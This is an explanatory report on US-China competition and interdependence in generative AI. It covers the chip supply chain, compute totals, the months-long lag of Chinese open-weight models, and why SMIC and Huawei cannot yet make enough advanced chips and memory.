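# Competition and cooperation between the United States and China over generative AI, and their dependence on each other's technology and resources

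## What does generative AI need, and which countries supply it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video on request, and increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The United States and China lead the world in it. Their companies compete for customers, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Neither country makes everything that generative AI needs. American companies design most of the chips it runs on, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them using Dutch, Japanese and American machines. That company also adds memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Chinese refineries supply many of the minerals that the electronics industry uses.

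### Training a model and running it

A generative model is a very large mathematical function. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The computer picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many image generators follow a different procedure, but the rest of this description fits them too. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine what the function does, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

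Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The developer's computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters to produce output without changing them.

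Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding, and a rule of thumb gives their size. To process one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out the corrections in training costs about twice as much again. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, then:

- training takes about 6 × N × D operations in all
- running takes about 2 × N operations per token

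Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, at 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second from 200,000 chips. At full rated speed, one of those chips would need about 3,800 years to train the model, and all of Colossus would need a week. In practice, training would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes only two seconds of one chip's time, but a service that gave a billion such answers a day would use as much processing in two months as training did. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the processing needed for both training and answering without changing the ratio between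 them much.

Compute is the processing capacity that AI chips in data centres supply for training and running models. The hardware for the Colossus supercomputer cost about $7 billion, and the machine drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Pilz and colleagues attributed most of that growth to bigger and faster machines, with more chips and better ones contributing about equally. Growth has not slowed since their study. The research group Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

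Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million. Most of this computing power probably does not go to frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, which puts OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 1.7 million. Companies use the rest for smaller models and the many other services that run on the same chips.

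### The supply chain, step by step

The supply chain for generative AI begins with refined minerals. Chips, servers, cables and cooling systems contain dozens of metals, and refining tends to be concentrated in fewer countries than mining. The International Energy Agency found in its 2026 survey of critical minerals that projects to diversify supply were still mostly mines, with less progress in refining. Indonesia is the top refiner of nickel, and China is the top refiner of the other main energy minerals. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, noted a small shift to countries outside China in the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

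The supply of gallium, a metal used in certain specialised chips, is extremely concentrated. Schnebele (2026) estimated in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, that China makes 99% of the world's primary supply. The United States has made no primary gallium since 1987. Export controls are legal rules that require a licence to send goods or technology to certain countries or users, or forbid it altogether. China put export controls on gallium in August 2023, banned all exports of it to the United States in December 2024, and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025.

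Generative AI also depends on the machines that make chips. A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report, describes a cycle in which machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch away the areas the pattern leaves exposed, and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. These machines are therefore a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that a state with power over them can cut others off.

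ASML's share of all chipmaking equipment is much lower than its share of EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it first, ahead of three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and AMEC have been gaining customers at home as foreign suppliers pulled back under US-led restrictions, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) called their share of the world market modest.

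Most companies that design AI chips own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Its published market shares are lower because they cover chips of every kind, and they vary with which companies count as foundries. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives TSMC three-quarters of the sales of companies that make chips for others. IDC (2026) expected TSMC to have 44% for the year in a wider industry that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Neither figure matters much to buyers of AI chips, who have almost no alternative to TSMC. China's largest foundry, SMIC, ranks third in Counterpoint Research's list, but restrictions on chipmaking machines make it costly for China to produce AI chips on the scale that frontier models require.

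AI processors need fast memory beside them. In testimony to the US Congress, Oxman (2026) divided chips broadly into logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which hold data. When a model runs, the processor has to fetch parameters from memory again for each new token, and it sits idle if they arrive slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right next to the processor. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists the Chinese company CXMT with 10% of the market for DRAM, the general type of memory, up from 4% a year before, but does not list it for HBM.

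Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in HBM sales, but both companies are Korean, so the supplying country would be the same. SK hynix led in the second quarter of 2026. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung led in the third, with $8.7 billion in sales against $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein worked it out from regional export statistics.

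Advanced packaging joins processor and memory on a single base. TSMC also leads in this step, with a method called CoWoS. Demand has exceeded capacity since 2023, and *Taiwan at the Core* reports that the shortage has spread from packaging to the equipment, base materials and other parts it needs. TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to IDC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks advanced logic, memory and packaging together because a shortage of any one of them limits the supply of finished chips.

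American companies are strongest in chip design and software. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips designed for their own data centres. *Taiwan at the Core* gives Google about 40% of the market for such custom AI chips in 2025, Amazon 29% and Huawei, China's main AI chip company, 18%. But that market was worth only about $14 billion, while Nvidia sold $126 billion worth of semiconductors that year. Nvidia's position also rests on CUDA, the software programmers use to program its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

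The finished chips go into data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the biggest American technology companies' spending on data centres at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

China's share is harder to estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs data to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by buyer instead and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The second figure is probably too low because it excludes smuggled chips. Both are far below the American share.

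*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China layer by layer with the "G7+", its term for the United States and its partners, and judges China ahead in energy. According to the paper, power supply and transmission are the main limit on new data centres outside China. China has spare power but too few good chips to use it on.

Goujon and colleagues put the United States and China at parity in AI models, counting both how good the models are and how widely people adopt them. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the two countries together account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

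OpenAI, Google and the American company Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Most leading Chinese developers instead release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Users can adapt these models freely, and the developer cannot take them back.

Distillation, a second term that comes up constantly in disputes between the two countries, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training text. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the disputes are about distilling another company's. Goujon and colleagues list distillation, along with smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, among the partial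 ways round China's shortage of compute.

The chain ends with users, and American companies earn far more from them than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together take in about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue understates the reach of Chinese models, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. If AI moves into robots, vehicles and other machines, more of its users will encounter it through hardware, where Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant.

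The table sets the steps side by side. It assigns companies to the country where they have their headquarters.

| Step | Leader and latest share | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | China for most, Indonesia for nickel; the top refiner's share averaged 72% in 2025, rare earths excluded | No primary gallium | Leads | IEA; Schnebele |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands): 20% of all sales and the only EUV supplier, 2025 | Three of the top five firms | Small but growing | TechInsights; 24/7 Wall St. |
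| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan): 75% of foundry sales, third quarter of 2026 | GlobalFoundries, 3% | SMIC, 5% | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50% and Samsung 33% (South Korea), second quarter of 2026 | Micron, 18% | None listed | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan); no comparable share | Depends on TSMC for leading chips | Not among the leaders | *Taiwan at the Core*; IDC |
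| Chip design and software | Nvidia (United States): over 60% of AI compute | Leads | Huawei: under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 | Stanford HAI; Epoch AI |
| Data centres | United States: 72% of AI compute since 2022 | Leads | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Electricity | China; no single share | Supply limits new sites | Leads | Goujon and colleagues |
| Models | United States and China: nearly all frontier training compute | Strongest closed models | Strong open-weight models | Poleg; Goujon and colleagues |
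| Users, by revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic (United States) | Leads | Six firms earn about 10% as much | Epoch AI |

Neither the United States nor China is strong at every step of the supply chain. The United States leads in design, data centres and revenue, but it refines few of the minerals and its foundries are tiny compared with TSMC. China leads in minerals and electricity but is weak or absent at most of the steps between the mineral and the finished chip, where companies from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea lead. Goujon and colleagues describe semiconductors as a layer that the G7+ dominates, but they count Taiwan, South Korea and the whole European Union on the American side. Without those partners, the United States could design the chips but would struggle to make them. Epoch AI modelled both a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade, and estimates that China is 2.7 times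 as exposed as the United States to a disruption in the supply of semiconductors.

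## How far apart are the United States and China in AI?

The best public Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. The United States is much further ahead in compute, with at least seven times as much as China, and American companies invest far more. China has the stronger electricity supply. The evidence on use and talent is too patchy to give a single number.

### Models

Analysts usually express the gap between models in months. They combine a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, into one score. They then find when the first rival to score at least as high as the trailing model came out. The lag is the time between that date and the day the trailing model reached its score.

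Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far open-weight models lag using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

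The result depends a good deal on the date of the count. When Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and the lag on that date was 52 days. A lag in months also does not show how far ahead the leader is today. Anthropic raised the top score to 368 when it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but this did not change Kimi's lag, because the calculation uses only the date when a rival first reached 337.

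Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, but the figure also works as a national comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further back, at 177 days behind.

Chinese models lag more in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Part of the difference from Raschka's three-month estimate is due to timing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were not yet public. Timing cannot explain all of it, because Epoch AI, which also produced the cybersecurity estimate, found in May that open-weight models trailed by an average of only four months on its index of general ability. A general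 index averages over subjects, and Chinese models are further behind in some than in others. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months.

Government testers have reached similar results on cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open-weight models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

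The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those whose questions are private. This is probably because developers can train towards a test they can see, and because published answers get into training data. Tests also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared models from different periods on different benchmarks because the tests that defined the frontier in 2023 were mostly simple questions. Two indexes from the same company can also give different results. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on a second Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

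All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, but gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived, giving GLM-5.3 as their example. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. If their dates are right, the gap on this one ability was at least five months, because Anthropic must have had its model for some time before announcing it. Chinese companies may hold back models too, and outsiders don't know how many either side has, so the public lag is a poor guide to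 the gap between their laboratories. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, two to three times Raschka's figure.

### Compute

By Epoch AI's count, the United States received 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The American share is rising and was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the same data as reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share of chips, 18%, is higher than its share of compute because many of its chips are weaker models. These two shares imply that the average AI chip in China is a little over half as fast as the world average.

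Other ways of counting give a wider gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a US-to-China ratio of nine to one. Epoch AI's count by owner, which leaves out smuggled chips, implies about fourteen to one at the end of 2025. In March 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 75% of the capacity on their list of supercomputers and China had 15%. The list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so China's share has not necessarily fallen since then.

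Estimates of each country's total are even rougher. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the 60 or so largest sites tracked by Epoch AI had capacity equivalent to about 12 million H100 chips in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, compared with Stanford HAI's older figure of 17.1 million. Based on Epoch AI's shares by location, the United States would host about 32 million and China a little over 4 million. Chinese companies would own about 2 million if their share of the world total were still about 5%, as it was at the end of 2025.

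Only three of those 60 or so sites are in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They had no official figure for its capacity, so they worked it out from above:

1. They bought satellite images and measured the cooling equipment on and around each building. The heat that the equipment can remove shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too little cooling for AI chips.
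2. They checked which buildings were running. Moving fans leave coloured ghosts in satellite images, and one cooling tower gave off what looked like water vapour. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.
3. They inferred the chips inside from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the speed of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type.

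Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, but these would still be far smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by early 2028.

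Analysts resort to counting cooling towers because there is little public data on Chinese systems. Pilz and colleagues noted that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their supercomputers. Smugglers do not report where their chips go, and counts by location credit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to the host country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know what Chinese users do with compute unless it requires suppliers to identify their customers.

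Measuring in H100-equivalents adds a further error, because the unit compares only the peak speed of chips and leaves out their memory, the connections between them and the quality of their software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new chips can outperform older ones at running models by much more than their peak speed suggests. Since most of the newest chips go to the United States, H100-equivalents probably understate the American lead in running models.

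### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

A developer needs only a small part of a country's compute to train one model. Training the trillion-parameter model from the previous section would take Horinger about 17 days at full rated speed. In practice it might take a month or two, a delay that a determined company can accept.

Chinese developers have also learned to use resources more efficiently. Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources", according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models. Chan described some of the methods in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. A standard language model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, a step called attention, and the computation required grows quickly with the length of the text. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, designed a "sparse" form of attention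 that reduces this computation, and Zhipu has adopted it. Moonshot built a different design that can handle a million tokens at a time with much less compute and memory. Distillation from American models may also keep the gap small.

A shortage of compute does more harm after training, and in the experiments before it, than during training itself. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers, an advantage that comparing the two countries' best models does not capture. Parrack adds that some of those workers would be AI researchers, so more compute would also speed up the development of the next model. If that is right, a lead in compute could turn into a growing lead in models.

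Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. China has built some of the infrastructure to do this. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that has linked computing centres in 40 cities since December 2025, reportedly with 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the efficiency figure is a claim by the network's operators. Pooling would help with a single very large training run, but it would not increase China's total number of chips.

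### Electricity, investment, use and talent

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity faster. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes this construction, which includes floating wind turbines 70 kilometres offshore, as a way for China to narrow the gap in AI. The extra electricity can compensate for inefficient chips. China's Horinger data centre draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while xAI's first Colossus data centre in the United States drew about 1.5.

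China's electricity supply cannot make up for its shortage of chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and about 2.4 gigawatts of power. China's grid could supply the power, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only 907,000 of these chips in total by the end of March 2026. In the United States, companies that can buy chips are waiting for power to run them.

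American companies also spend much more. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in 2026, according to Introl. That is about a tenth of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment gave for the largest American technology companies. China's industry ministry plans $532 billion of investment in computing over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). Even if none of that overlapped with the companies' own spending, the two together would come to about a quarter of the American figure in an average year. The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, or 9.8 × 10²¹ operations a second. That equals 5 to 10 million H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and is less than a third of the rough American total today.

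There is no good common measure of use. American AI companies earn far more revenue than Chinese ones, but revenue partly reflects price. Moonshot, for example, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in the country in June 2025, more than the population of the United States. The count gives little indication of how often people use it or how much work it does for them.

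Wang argues that revenue and compute reinforce the American lead in talent. American companies can pay higher salaries, and researchers also want to work where they have strong colleagues and more chips for their experiments. Many of those who come are from China. The argument addresses what attracts researchers, but it does not show how many come, stay in China or go back.

### What each government says it is trying to win

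The American government describes AI as a race. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, aims for global dominance in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan promises lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to allied countries.

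China's main AI policy document puts more emphasis on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines aim for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but set no date for overtaking American models. They describe AI as an international public good, as China's government also does when it promotes its technology to other countries.

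In JPMorganChase's reading of these policies, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive strategic advantage, while China is betting that adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more in the end. The policies do differ in emphasis, but they overlap. The American plan also calls for faster adoption and supports open-weight models, and the Chinese guidelines also call for better basic models and more compute.

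The compute gap also constrains China's bet on widespread adoption. To put AI in nine-tenths of its applications, China has to run models constantly for hundreds of millions of people, which takes far more chips than training a model that is at most three months behind the best American models.

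## Why can China not yet make enough advanced chips itself?

China can design capable AI chips and manufacture some of them, but not nearly as many as its companies want. SMIC, its leading foundry, has no EUV machines, and China's memory makers cannot yet supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's this year, and could be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM.

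### Fine circuits without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto the coated wafer. Light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern, so lines that are too close together blur into one. The smallest pitch, or distance from one line to the next, that a single exposure can print is

pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × NA)

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer and reach an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and a limit of about 20. Factories do a little worse than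 this in practice.

The finest wiring in SMIC's best process, called N+3, has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, as STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found by taking apart a Huawei phone processor. An EUV machine could print that in one exposure. Export bans keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC gets there with DUV machines and a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

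1. The DUV machine prints lines at four times the final pitch.
2. A second machine coats the lines with a thin film, and a third etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. The factory removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, so there are twice as many lines at half the pitch.
4. The factory repeats the coating, etching and removal, using the walls as the new starting lines.
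5. Further exposures cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

One round of doubling would take DUV only to about 36 nanometres, which is why SMIC needs two.

The method works well enough that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 108 million for TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV, according to the technology site KOCPC. But N6 belongs to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, and TSMC has moved on several generations since. (These names are labels and no longer measure any part of the chip.) According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, N+3 is significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Density is also a poor guide to power use. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the Kirin 9030 phone processor is significantly less energy-efficient than its foreign competitors.

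### Working chips per wafer

Each extra step can misalign a layer or leave a speck of dirt. Tom's Hardware says that achieving SMIC's density raises costs, constrains designers more tightly and increases the risk to yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but a TechInsights analyst quoted by the website 3DTested expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges".

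AI chips suffer most because they are large. In the simplest model, defects land at random and one is enough to ruin a chip, so

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

The Ascend 910B, an older chip, probably measures about 7 square centimetres, according to an estimate by 3DTested. About 75 chips of that size fit on a standard wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about half of them, or 37, would work. With 0.2 defects, only about a quarter, or 19, would work. At that higher defect rate, 82% of phone chips measuring 1 square centimetre would still work. These defect rates are only illustrations, but they show how a process that is good enough for phone chips can be very wasteful for AI chips.

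Chipmakers reduce the loss from defects by building a processor from several smaller pieces of silicon, called dies. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia has done this since 2024, partly because its designs had reached the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that smaller dies also have better yields. Huawei does it too. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found two dies in the Ascend 950PR they tested. They write that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and sells the weaker memory with the weaker processors, whereas Nvidia sorts only the processors. Two chips called 950PR can therefore differ quite a lot, and a count of chips shipped may overstate the compute delivered.

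### Memory and packaging

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory chips, runs copper connections vertically through them, then stacks and bonds them. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. In a 12-layer stack, if each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 89% of stacks work, but if that chance falls to 95%, only 54% do.

No Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), although Huawei ships chips with HBM whose maker it does not name. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei has designed memory with twice as many data connections as the current standard and will present the design in February 2027. The design is evidence of good engineering, but it does not show that a factory can produce the memory in large numbers.

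However, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK hynix, and asked some to find their own. The two Korean companies are not allowed to sell this memory to China. Smugglers reportedly attach it to worthless processors, carry the packages in from Hong Kong, and then melt the solder to remove it. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for how much memory is smuggled, and both Korean companies say they comply with the rules. Still, one would expect a price rise this large if Chinese-made HBM were scarce.

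Advanced packaging can partly make up for weak processors. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China could compensate for its older process by doubling its wafer output and using advanced packaging to join smaller dies. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, aiming to match the density of TSMC's coming A14 generation, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Stacking saves space and shortens connections, but it doesn't save wafers, because two layers of circuits need twice as much silicon. It also makes the chip harder to cool.

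### How many chips do Huawei and SMIC make?

SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and it describes this estimate as conservative. It calculated that Huawei's Ascend line would need at most 20,000 of these wafers a month. On these figures, China has enough capacity for processor dies.

But other companies want the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that competition as a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and raising prices. Even after new capacity comes online, JP Morgan's analysts allow six months to process a wafer and two more for packaging, according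 to 3DTested.

Most public figures for Huawei's chip output are targets. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, gives about 750,000 for the Ascend 950PR in 2026 and names production capacity, not demand, as the main limit on its sister chip, the 950DT. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* mentions a plan for about 600,000 of the older 910C, and a post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki gives a goal of about 100,000 for the 950DT. If those two plans are also for 2026, the three total about 1.45 million chips. Actual output may be lower. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog quotes a report that Huawei's earlier projections included dies already in its inventory and relied on the company's own yield estimates.

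Even meeting the targets would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, deliberately assumed a very high output for Huawei of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would then produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure for 2026 with an estimate based on the supply of memory. Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

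### An Ascend chip at work

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests averaged 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 0.28 seconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short largely because DeepSeek had already processed and cached most of the input for earlier requests.

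DeepSeek's tests also compare the Ascend 950DT with a rival chip, probably Nvidia's Blackwell, the other design that the code supports. For a single user on a lightly loaded system, the Ascend wrote 332 tokens a second, or 94% of the rival's speed, according to CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). Its total throughput was only 33% of the rival's in reading input and 42% in writing output. A user might hardly notice the difference in speed, but DeepSeek needs two to three Ascend chips to do the work of one rival chip.

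The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second between memory and processor, half the 8 that Nvidia specifies for Blackwell. The best evidence on energy use comes from the previous generation of chips. Huawei's Horinger data centre draws about 40% more power per unit of compute than the first Colossus, and the gap with Nvidia's newest chips is probably wider.

Software explains less of the shortfall than it used to. Programmers have written code for Nvidia's CUDA for nearly two decades, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, remains much smaller, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Chinese developers therefore have to rewrite and tune many of the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the chip. DeepSeek has done much of this work for its own models and released the results for free. Its code for sparse attention reaches 98.5% of the Ascend hardware's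 peak speed, according to CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), so better software can hardly speed up that operation any further. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

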